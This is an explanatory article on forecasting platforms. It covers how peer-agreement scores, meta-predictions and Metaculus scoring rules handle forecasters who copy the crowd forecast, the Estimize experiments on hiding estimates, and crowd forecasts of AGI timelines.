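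Another score measures how close a person's forecasts are to a probability calculated from the crowd's answers. The other three are higher for people whose answers correlate with those of randomly chosen peers. Wang and colleagues then average only the forecasts of the top 10% of scorers or the top ten, whichever is more people.

The theory relies on two assumptions. First, the questions are independent and similar in kind, so a person's accuracy on some of them indicates their accuracy on the rest. Second, once we know the outcome of a question, knowing one person's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Under this assumption, two good forecasters may often agree, but only because both are often right.

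The researchers tested the method on 14 datasets, including four from the Good Judgment Project and seven from MIT. They dropped people with fewer than 15 forecasts and used only each person's last forecast on a question. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the method's average Brier score was between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on which of the five scores the researchers used, compared with 0.145 for the mean of everyone's forecasts and 0.159 for an extremized average.

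These gains are large for a method that needs no outcomes, but they were much smaller on the three datasets from another tournament, where people made fewer than 40 forecasts each on average. On one of the MIT datasets, where the majority was right on only 62% of the questions, the selected people scored 0.26 to 0.27, worse than forecasting 50% every time. The method compares people with their peers, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the peers share.

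### Why agreement can reward copying

Copying breaks the assumption that people agree only because of the truth. Suppose ten people answer many yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out Yes. Five of them do their own research and are right 70% of the time. The sixth is right 60% of the time, and the other four always copy the sixth.

Any two researchers agree on 58% of the questions, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. A researcher and a copier agree on 54%. The copiers agree with each other and with the person they copy on every question.

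| | Accuracy | Average agreement with the other nine | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each researcher | 70% | 56% | 0.06 |
| Each copier, and the person they copy | 60% | 74% | 0.24 |

The last column uses one of the five peer assessment scores, which subtracts the matches expected by chance between two people. The correction doesn't help, because the copies match far more often than they would by chance. A platform that selected the top five people by either measure would choose the copiers and their source, and its answers would be right 60% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority vote of the five researchers.

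When people copy a good crowd forecast instead of a mediocre individual's, the selected group is accurate, but its forecast only repeats the crowd forecast already displayed. A score based on closeness to the crowd favors these copiers most.

Wang and colleagues recommend caution with peer assessment scores when forecasters discuss questions before answering, or are machines trained on similar data. A platform that displays the crowd forecast raises much the same concern. The scores are therefore more promising for forecasts people make before they can see anyone else's.

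### The surprisingly popular answer

A platform can learn more by asking each person to predict what other people will answer, which is called a meta-prediction. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that ordinary votes favor shallow information that many people share over specialized knowledge that few have, and that weighting people by confidence doesn't reliably solve this. Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

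Suppose 100 people answer whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say Yes, and on average they expect 90% of people to agree with them. Forty say No because they know that the capital is Canberra, but they expect 70% to say Yes because the mistake is common. The average prediction is that 82% will say Yes. Only 60% do, so No is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though most people said Yes.

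The method works here because the people with the rarer knowledge also know what everybody else thinks. It needs only one question and no track records. But it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability, so it can't directly replace a crowd forecast such as 37%.

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use meta-predictions to adjust a numerical estimate. They ask people for their own judgment and for the average judgment they expect from the others. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, is

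adjusted forecast = 2 × (average forecast) − (average meta-prediction).

In other words, it moves the average forecast away from the average meta-prediction by the distance between them.

An example from Satopää shows why the second question helps. Two doctors each say a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy. As with the two observers of coin flips, the right combined probability depends on whether they used the same evidence or separate evidence, such as a scan and a blood test. Their meta-predictions may show which they used. Doctors who know they read the same scan will each expect the other to say 90%, so the pivot changes nothing. Doctors with separate evidence might expect only 85% from each other, because the other test could have found something. The pivot would then give 95%.

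We can check the size of the correction with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. A large crowd watches the same ten flips, and four are heads. Each person then privately watches another ten flips, with six heads on average, and reports the share of heads in all 20. The average forecast is 50%. Each person expects the others to have seen the same four heads, plus private flips that landed heads at the rate the person estimated, so the average meta-prediction is (4 + 5)/20 = 45%.

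The minimal pivot gives 2 × 50 − 45 = 55%, halfway between the average and the true value of 60%. Someone who knew that half of each person's flips were shared could double the correction and get 60%. The minimal pivot's correction is deliberately small because an outsider usually doesn't know how much information people share. The method can also produce impossible values, such as −2% when the average forecast is 3% and the average meta-prediction is 8%.

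### Tests of pivoting and later versions

Palley's dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, includes three experiments, one in which he controlled who shared which information and two in real-world settings. Overall, the minimal pivot significantly outperformed the simple average. In the online appendix of the 2019 paper, Palley and Soll report that the pivot helped most with coins that landed heads about half the time, and least with coins that nearly always landed the same way. That is a drawback for forecasting platforms, where many questions have a nearly certain answer.

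The comparison by Wang and colleagues is less encouraging. On the seven MIT datasets, which include meta-predictions, the minimal pivot beat the simple mean on four and lost on three. Its average Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.211 against 0.205. On several datasets, it also did worse than their method of selecting people by agreement. These questions weren't the kind of forecasts that platforms ask for, so we don't know which set of results is the better guide. We might expect pivoting to help when people share a lot of information and understand what others know, and to do harm when they misjudge what others know.

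*Neutral Pivoting* proposes a larger correction than the minimal pivot makes. This would be better in the coin example, but if people's meta-predictions are wrong, it will also enlarge the resulting error.

Palley and Satopää (2023) use the same two answers to give people different weights. If a platform gave more weight to people who predicted the average accurately, it could favor copiers, because someone who read the average off the screen would get one of the largest weights.

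### When a copier answers both questions

A copier would most naturally enter the displayed number as both the forecast and the meta-prediction. In the coin example, suppose 60% of the crowd watched the flips, and the other 40% arrived later, saw the average of 50%, and entered it for both. The average forecast is still 50%, but the average meta-prediction rises from 45% to 47%, so the pivot gives 53% instead of 55%. The copiers have reduced the correction by 40%, which equals their share of the crowd.

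Copiers do more damage if the displayed number is out of date. If they had copied an old value of 40%, the average forecast would be 46%, the average meta-prediction 43%, and the adjusted forecast 49%. Each copier pulls the result towards the copied number just as in a simple average, so pivoting doesn't protect against out-of-date numbers.

Copiers can make the surprisingly popular method choose the wrong answer. Suppose the platform displays the result after 100 people have answered the question about Sydney, and 100 copiers then arrive. They all answer Yes, like the majority, and predict that 60% will say Yes, which is the share on the screen. Now 80% of the crowd has said Yes, against an average prediction of 71%, so Yes becomes the surprisingly popular answer. Just 56 copiers would have been enough to reverse the result.

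Meta-predictions might still help identify copiers. Someone who enters the same number for the forecast and the meta-prediction on question after question claims to know nothing that the crowd doesn't. A platform could reasonably give that person less weight, although some honest forecasters have no private information either. But a copier who knew about the rule could enter 55% as the forecast and 50% as the meta-prediction. The pivot would treat the extra 5 points as private knowledge and count them twice.

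Careful forecasters cause a similar problem when they can see the crowd forecast, because they too will copy it as their answer to the second question. If everyone enters the displayed 50% as their meta-prediction, the meta-predictions no longer contain any information about what people share. The pivot then just doubles the average forecast's movement away from the displayed number. A platform using meta-predictions therefore has to collect them before it shows anyone the crowd forecast.

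## Scoring and display rules that make copying unprofitable

Weights and filters discount copied forecasts after people have entered them. A platform can also give people less reason to copy by changing how it scores forecasts and what it displays. This is difficult because the crowd forecast is usually better than what most people would produce on their own, and copying it takes a few seconds.

### A copying bot that would have won a tournament

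In early 2021, Metaculus tournaments displayed the median forecast from the first day of each question to the last. Metaculus (2022) later calculated that a simple bot copying the median on every question in one of these, the Trade Signal Tournament, would have finished first and won around 15% of the prize pool while adding no new information.

The prize formula explains why. Metaculus then used the Relative score, the natural logarithm of a person's forecast for the true outcome divided by the median's, averaged over the question's life. It added up each person's Relative scores and calculated

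take = coverage × e^(total score),

where coverage is the share of the time for which the person had a forecast standing. Everyone then got a share of the prize money in proportion to their take. A copier always has a Relative score of zero, and e⁰ is 1, so a bot with full coverage has a take of 1. That was a good result, because the median is hard to beat and most people's totals were negative. Someone with 75% coverage needed a total above +0.29 to overtake the bot.

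Metaculus was more worried about the bot's owner sharing it with ten friends. If one bot with a take of 1 gets 15% of the money, everyone else's takes add up to about 5.7. Ten such bots would get 10 out of 15.7, or 64% of the money.

### The four-day example

Metaculus illustrates its remedy with a tournament of three questions, each scheduled to stay open for four days, and a $1,000 prize pool. Three people, A, B and C, compete against a bot. The platform hides the median for the first two days of each question, and the bot copies it from the third day on.

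The first question is whether the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2021, and it resolves Yes. B enters 90% on the second day, when the median is 25%, and leaves it there. On the third and fourth days the median is 55%, so the bot enters 55% and scores zero. B's Relative score is 1.28 for the second day and 0.49 for each of the next two, which averages 0.57 over the four days.

| Forecaster | Total score | Coverage | Take | Prize | Prize if only the hidden days count towards coverage |
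|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | 83% | 0.66 | $108 | $149 |
| B | 1.85 | 75% | 4.78 | $779 | $799 |
| C | −0.89 | 67% | 0.27 | $45 | $52 |
| Bot | 0 | 42% | 0.42 | $68 | $0 |

The bot wins $68, more than C, who made independent forecasts on two of the questions. Hiding the median for half the time only cuts the bot's coverage and prize by about half, compared with showing it throughout. The prize drops to zero when coverage is measured only over the hidden period, because the bot has no forecast standing then.

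A slightly better bot could enter 50% to earn coverage while the median is hidden, then copy the median once it is shown. Metaculus estimated from the Trade Signal Tournament and one other tournament that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would have put this bot below the 50th percentile, with very little prize money. Metaculus called the analysis preliminary, and two tournaments are a small sample.

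Two of the estimate's assumptions are further reasons for caution. First, it assumes a longer hidden period than has been usual. When Metaculus overhauled its scores in late 2023, the default was two to three days, which is less than 20% of the time for any question open more than 15 days. Second, it assumes that the bot has nothing better than 50% to enter. Bots can now get forecasts from language models, and such bots do well in open tournaments. But a bot that does this isn't just copying during the hidden period, and its early forecast may be useful.

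### What a copier earns under each score

Metaculus replaced the Relative score with the Peer score partly because so many people had negative Relative scores, which demoralized them and discouraged them from entering tournaments. The average Peer score is zero, so many people can have positive scores. But the change also made copying more profitable.

Suppose five people forecast 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and a sixth copies the median of 70%. The copier beats the average score of the other five whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the copier's log score is −0.357 and the others average −0.422, a gain of 6.6 points for the copier. If it doesn't, the copier's log score is −1.204 and the others average −1.309, a gain of 10.5 points.

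This is possible because averaging log scores amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities. The five people's probabilities have a geometric mean of 65.5% for Yes and 27.0% for No, which add up to only 92.5%. Because the total is below 100%, a single forecast can exceed both means, and every entry between 65.5% and 73.0% earns a positive Peer score whatever happens.

| Score | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average if its chance is 70% |
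|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peer | +6.6 | +10.5 | +7.7 |
| Baseline | +49 | −74 | +12 |

Someone who copies the mean forecast always gains points when the others disagree. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen prove the equivalent result for Brier scores in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. So when a score compares people with the average of the others' scores, someone who knows nothing about a question should enter the mean forecast instead of leaving the question blank. Copying the median can lose points. For example, if three people say 10%, 10% and 90%, someone who copies the median of 10% loses 73 points if the event happens.

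A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment's public forecasting site, objected when Lawsen and Sempere published an earlier version of their criticism. He wrote that relative scoring makes copying pointless, because a copier gets the same result as someone who doesn't forecast. Both claims are right, depending on the comparison. A copier gains nothing when the score compares people with the crowd forecast, as the Relative score did, but usually gains something when it compares them with the average person, as the Peer score does. Sempere, whose theorem describes this weakness in Peer scores, had suggested the idea behind them to Metaculus.

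The Baseline score rewards copiers most over many questions, because Metaculus ranks people by their total. If the Community Prediction is well calibrated, copying a 70% forecast earns 12 points on average, and copying a 95% forecast earns 71. When a user asked whether someone could collect endless points this way, Metaculus agreed that a permanent copier would get a high total, but said that hidden periods reduce the problem somewhat and that it would act if the problem became serious.

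### The present tournament rule and spot scores

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament participants by the sum of their Peer scores, giving some questions less weight when they are closely related to others. A question someone didn't forecast adds zero. Prizes are proportional to the square of the sum, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing.

Squaring favors people who do much better than a copier. Someone with 1,500 points gets nine times as much money as a copier with 500. Tournaments that ended after 1 June 2025 also pay no prizes under $50, which probably excludes many copiers. But because points are summed across questions, people can still gain by forecasting on more of them. A person who earns 30 points on each of five carefully researched questions has 150 points, and a copier who earns 7.7 points on each of 20 questions has 154.

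The present rule is better than the old one at limiting groups of copiers, at least in small crowds. If the example had ten copiers, each would compete mostly against other copies and get a score only 36% as large as a lone copier's. Squaring the scores gives the ten a combined claim on the prize pool 1.3 times that of a single copier. In a crowd with 100 independent forecasters, though, ten copiers hardly affect one another, and their combined claim is more than eight times that of one copier.

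Squaring also rewards luck, because the average of a squared score is the square of the average score plus the variance. If a forecaster gains 10 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 50, the variance of their total score is 2.5 times the square of its average after ten questions, but a tenth of it after 250. This is why Metaculus says the method is "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions.

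Hiding the Community Prediction at first does less to discourage copying under this rule than under the hidden-coverage version of the old rule. If the prediction appears a quarter of the way through a question, someone who starts copying it then still gets three quarters of the usual gain.

Spot scores close this gap by counting only the forecast in place at one moment, normally when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. Someone waiting to copy it has no forecast at that moment and scores zero. Entering a default forecast instead risks losing points. If everyone else forecasts 5% and that is the true probability, a forecast of 50% loses 49 points on average.

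Spot scores can't stop people from copying a number displayed somewhere else, such as a prediction market's price for the same event. They also give people no reason to update after the reveal. Metaculus normally averages scores over time because it wants accurate forecasts throughout a question's life, which requires people to keep returning.

### Ideas Metaculus considered

In the document explaining its 2023 scores, Metaculus listed several ideas for measuring judgment without requiring constant updates. One was a leaderboard based on each person's last forecast before the Community Prediction is revealed, which is close to what spot scores now measure. Another was to take Peer scores 10% of the way through a question's lifetime. The Community Prediction may already be visible by then, so this would do little to discourage copying.

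A third idea was to weight each Peer score by how long the person had a forecast on the question. Under the average that Metaculus used at the time, someone who joined halfway and then did 20 points better than the others got only +10 for the question. The weighting would remove this penalty for arriving late. But it would also help copiers, who arrive late because they have to wait for a number to copy.

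In its reply about endless points, Metaculus also mentioned the possibility of calculating accuracy without forecasts at or near the Community Prediction. A copier could easily get around this. If the Community Prediction is 20% and the rule excludes forecasts within 2 percentage points of it, entering 23% lowers the score by an average of only 0.3 points when the event's true chance is 20%, so the copier would still collect nearly the whole Peer score. A researcher who concluded that the chance was 21% would get no credit, and so would also have a reason to enter 23%.

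### Paying only for changes to the forecast

A market scoring rule, an idea developed by the economist Robin Hanson, avoids paying copiers by having a single public forecast that anyone can replace. Whoever replaces it later receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. With log scores and a scale of $100, three people might do the following:

| Person | Change | Payment if Yes | Payment if No |
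|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 50% to 70% | +$34 | −$51 |
| Kim | leaves it at 70% | $0 | $0 |
| Lee | 70% to 80% | +$13 | −$41 |

Jo can't change the score of the forecast she replaces, so she does best by entering what she believes, as with an ordinary proper score. Each person starts from the previous person's forecast, so the payments add up to the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. A sponsor who starts at 50% can therefore never lose more than $69, however many people take part. Copying the current forecast earns nothing, and the next person can replace that forecast however many people have repeated it.

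The Relative score also gives a copier zero, but it keeps comparing a person with the median as it moves, so Jo would have to keep updating to protect a good score. Under the market scoring rule, she can make one good correction and leave.

One drawback of the rule is that Kim gets nothing even if she spent an evening checking the 70% before deciding it was right. Lawsen made a similar point in the discussion under the earlier version of the criticism, replying to a reader who saw nothing wrong with rewarding people for correcting the crowd. He noted that a forecaster who correctly agrees with the crowd makes its forecast more resistant to later bad entries but earns no points. The rule also rewards whoever reads a headline first as much as it would reward someone who reached the same number through careful research.

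Small corrections earn little even when they matter a lot. Lowering a large dam's estimated chance of failure from 3% to 0.1% would earn about $3 if the dam holds, as is likely. In the same discussion, Sempere pointed out that fees and interest can make such corrections unprofitable in real markets. One remedy is to pay more per correction on important questions, which he and others had tried in some experiments.

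### Paying for costly research

None of these scores adjusts for the effort that research takes. Economists have treated effort as a choice and asked which proper scoring rule gives forecasters the strongest incentive to make it when payments are capped.

In a simple version, the displayed forecast is 50% and well calibrated, and Mina can copy it for free. She can also do research that costs her $10 worth of time. The research is equally likely to lead her to a belief of 70% or 30%, and either belief will be well calibrated. The platform can't tell whether she did the research, and it can pay her anything from zero to B.

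Suppose the platform pays B × (1 − Brier score). If Mina copies the 50%, her Brier score is 0.25 and she gets 0.75B. If she does the research and reports honestly, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and she gets 0.79B on average. The extra 0.04B covers the $10 cost of her research only if B is at least $250. With B at $250, the platform would pay her $187.50 for copying.

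The 0.04 is the variance of the beliefs her research might lead to, since each is 0.2 away from the displayed forecast and 0.2² = 0.04. This holds in general for the Brier score, so research that moves beliefs half as much earns only a quarter as much.

A different rule would pay Mina B if her forecast is on the correct side of 50%, nothing if it is on the wrong side, and B/2 if she stays at 50%. Copying earns her 0.5B. Research earns her 0.7B on average, because her belief is on the correct side 70% of the time. The extra 0.2B covers the $10 cost of research when B is only $50. No proper rule with payments between zero and B gives Mina a stronger incentive to do the research, because the payment already varies by the full B between right and wrong.

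If the displayed forecast is 20%, the platform can pay as follows: if the event happens, each person who forecast higher gets B, and if it doesn't, each person who forecast lower gets B/4. Someone who has done no research expects 0.2B from either side, so they have no reason to prefer one.

This rule rewards effort well but is poor at eliciting probabilities. Mina gets the same payment for 51% as for 99%, so she has no reason to lie but also no reason to be precise. Adding a small Brier payment would give her a reason to be precise, but would weaken the rule somewhat. The rule also relies on the displayed forecast being up to date. If it is old, anyone who has seen the news can choose the correct side without doing research.

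In this model, the Relative score subtracts the copier's payment, so copying no longer earns the free $187.50. But it doesn't make research more attractive, because research still earns the same extra 0.04B. Mina can also lose money under this score, which volunteers may not accept.

### Other ways that scores distort forecasts

Besides the problem of copying, Sempere and Lawsen show that people who want a good average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions. Someone whose average is 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. At 50%, for example, the best possible expected score is 0.25, which would worsen their average.

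When a score compares people with one another, someone could also game it by opening puppet accounts and making bad forecasts with them, so that their main account looks more accurate. The Peer score has this weakness, although exploiting it takes more work than copying.

Prizes for the top few places encourage exaggeration. In a simulation with five questions and 30 other participants, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast gained much less.

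Their most serious finding is that the Brier score Good Judgment's public site used at the time was not proper. The site averaged scores over only the time a question was open, so a question that resolved early counted as much as one that ran its full term. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question will otherwise resolve No after a year. Forecasts for the first two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by entering 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, for those two weeks.

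Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the US government's forecasting tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. It also said that its professional superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper score. That answers the concern about its paid forecasts but not about the public site, from which it recruited new superforecasters.

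A Metaculus representative replied to the criticism under *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, the 2020 forum post that preceded the paper. The representative said that more than 20 questions per contest would probably make winning by extreme forecasts very unlikely. Paying people strictly in proportion to their accuracy would avoid the problem, but the law might treat it as betting. The representative also defended the complicated points system that Metaculus then used, because people find it harder to exploit a formula they can't easily understand. Metaculus has since replaced the points with simpler scores.

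Having many questions is a weaker safeguard against dishonest forecasts than the reply suggested. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues) shows that when the highest total score wins, contestants don't always become roughly honest as the number of events grows. This result doesn't apply directly to current Metaculus tournaments, which divide the money among many people, but it does apply to anyone who cares mainly about finishing first.

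### Hiding estimates on a live platform

The best evidence on hiding the crowd forecast comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict companies' earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) analyzed 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 quarterly earnings reports, using the site's activity logs to see who had looked at other people's estimates before making their own. People who had looked gave less weight to their private information, and their own forecasts were more accurate. But the average of everyone's forecasts was less accurate when more people had looked.

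Looking was voluntary, so people who looked may have known less to begin with. Da and Huang therefore ran experiments with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, they hid the information from randomly chosen users and asked them for a blind forecast. They matched each blind forecast with one that another user made at about the same time with full information. Individual informed forecasts were more accurate, but the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the informed ones.

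After each blind forecast, the site revealed the hidden information and let the person revise, so the same people produced both a blind average and a revised average. For the 13 stocks in the pilot, the blind average was more accurate ten times, the revised average twice, and they tied once. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time. Thirteen stocks is a small sample, but this matched comparison also favors the blind forecasts.

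Because of these results, Estimize began hiding the average from all its users in November 2015, and its forecasts became more accurate over the following year. This improvement is weaker evidence than the experiments, since other things may have changed too.

Da and Huang also studied influential users, identified by how often others viewed them. They found that these users were no more accurate than anyone else, but when they forecast above the current average, the final average tended to rise. Their early mistakes therefore persisted in the final average instead of canceling out, as one would expect if people copied them.

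The Estimize experiments are closer to a forecasting platform than the Zurich study, which used factual questions, because the participants were real users with real information to lose. But Estimize users forecast earnings, which companies report every quarter, and the site combined their forecasts in a simple average. The Community Prediction gives old forecasts little weight, so early mistakes should fade faster there. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* notes that the wider research is also divided.

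### What hiding costs

The most obvious drawback of hiding the crowd forecast is that nobody can use it. Metaculus says it could hide the median permanently if it cared only about rewarding accuracy, but it also wants to give its partners and the public the best available forecast. Hiding the forecast for a few days does little harm on most questions, but it does more when the question is about a crisis and readers want an answer that week.

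Individuals also forecast less accurately when they can't see the crowd's forecast, as the Estimize experiments confirmed. Beginners may learn more slowly, because they can't immediately see that they said 80% when everyone else said 20%. Sempere and Lawsen are fairly relaxed about newcomers who stay near the median and adjust it slightly. They think these small adjustments may improve the crowd forecast, and that practice on many questions could make the newcomers better forecasters. We don't know how often either happens. When the language models on ForecastBench adjusted the market price, their forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price itself, but people may learn from their mistakes in a way that those models didn't.

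Hiding forecasts may also discourage people from sharing what they know. Competition already does this, since a useful comment helps rivals. When Sempere and Lawsen checked, five of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast on. These percentages are weak evidence, because anyone who forecasts on thousands of questions has no time to comment on most of them. But one top forecaster told them that he had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because he realized that sharing wasn't worthwhile. Forecasters probably have more reason to stay silent during a hidden period, when a comment containing a probability gives rivals the information the platform is withholding.

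Showing individual forecasts also helps discourage misleading comments. The Cultivate Labs developer pointed out that anyone who writes a misleading argument on his company's platforms still has to display their own probability, so others can see if the two don't match. A platform that hides individual forecasts along with the crowd forecast loses this check.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying people partly for the accuracy of the crowd forecast, which would give them a reason to share information. This works only if the platform pays each person directly for their score, because when people divide a fixed prize, helping a rival costs them money. Copiers would also receive this payment, so the scheme would encourage sharing without discouraging copying.

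The Estimize experiment suggests a compromise in which each person makes a blind forecast before seeing the crowd's number. The platform could build its crowd forecast from the blind entries and still let people learn from the comparison. This would be difficult on a site like Metaculus, where the crowd forecast is public after the hidden period, so anyone can look it up before entering a "blind" forecast. It would work best for people who join while the crowd forecast is still hidden from everyone.

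## How crowd forecasts of AI milestones differ

Most of the methods described so far need questions that resolve fairly often, and they work best when forecasters' errors are independent. Questions about AI milestones rarely resolve, and one burst of progress can settle several at once. They also attract people with firm convictions about AI, who may work hard on a forecast and still share a large error with everyone who agrees with them.

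### Two Metaculus questions about general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system that can do most of what a human mind can do. A forecasting question has to replace that idea with something an administrator can check. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user named Anthony, opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things:

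- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

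Some of these conditions have little to do with ability. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a very capable system could fail on a technicality. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by vote. Forecasters are therefore also predicting whether anyone will run the tests and how strictly the judges will interpret the rules.

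Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter requirements. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, the system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the other requirements as robotic skills and high scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

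In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI (about 1,900). The bracketed ranges in the table contain the middle half of the crowd's probability.

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 – December 2041) |
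| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, then nearly 10 months earlier by October. The median for general AI moved 27 months earlier between June and October. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* had reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the crowd had expected in early 2020.

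By late October 2026, the crowd was giving a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This could be reasonable, because the question resolves to the date when developers first publicly described a qualifying system. A forecaster may believe that an existing model meets the criteria and that the judges will eventually agree. The 25% could also come from people who entered a forecast in the spring and never updated it.

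### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panelists include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute chooses whom to invite and surveys many of them again in later waves, whereas anyone can join a Metaculus question at any time.

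Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote gives a higher bar, outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

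The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 median without its condition, which is that AGI arrives before 2100. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% at around 2057. That date is approximate because it combines the medians of different answers, but it is a better figure to compare with the Metaculus medians, which already allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives.

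Even so, the gap between 2030 and 2057 doesn't measure how much the two crowds disagree, because their questions set different requirements. A system could pass Metaculus's tests long before it met LEAP's standard of outperforming skilled professionals in every office job at an acceptable price. But a purely digital system could meet LEAP's standard and still fail Metaculus's robotics requirement.

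Answering LEAP's AGI question also partly means predicting what other panelists will agree on. Someone who thinks that AGI will come in 2040 but that experts will argue about it for ten years should answer 2050. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report after critics noticed that it had presented a forecast of the panel's later views as a plain probability.

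### The accuracy record on AI questions

In April 2023, Metaculus's track record page showed that the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.210 on 64 binary AI questions and 0.127 on 1,735 binary questions of all kinds. A narrower selection of AI questions gave 0.237, and some people concluded that the crowd did little better than chance.

Metaculus replied that year with its own analysis of 64 binary questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates. It scored the second group with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no forecasts that a probability curve implies, such as the chance that an event happens before March 2025.

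| | Binary questions | Quantities and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The crowd's error was 17% lower than that of a know-nothing forecast on binary questions and 44% lower on the others. The second figure slightly overstates the crowd's skill, because the know-nothing forecast on those questions spreads the probability evenly over the range the question's author chose, and a very wide range makes it easy to beat.

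Metaculus pointed out that hard questions can also produce a mediocre Brier score. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on events with a probability between about 30% and 70%. So the gap between 0.210 and 0.127 doesn't show how much is due to the crowd and how much to the subject.

The Metaculus Prediction, which used track-record weights and extremizing, did better than the Community Prediction on binary AI questions but worse on questions about quantities and dates. In the discussion, one of the researchers explained that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on its worst questions about quantities and dates, and that extremizing increased this overconfidence. A correction that improves forecasts of whether something will happen may therefore worsen forecasts of when it will happen, and the AGI questions are about dates.

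These scores predate most of the progress that people now forecast. More recent results come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in the summer and autumn of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, which tested competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

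Something similar has happened in LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, so the median forecast of 14% is certain to be too low.

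The miss is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader noted under the article, the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck could easily add or remove one or two. The question also counts only the best score by any model, so forecasters should have allowed for one of many models scoring well by luck.

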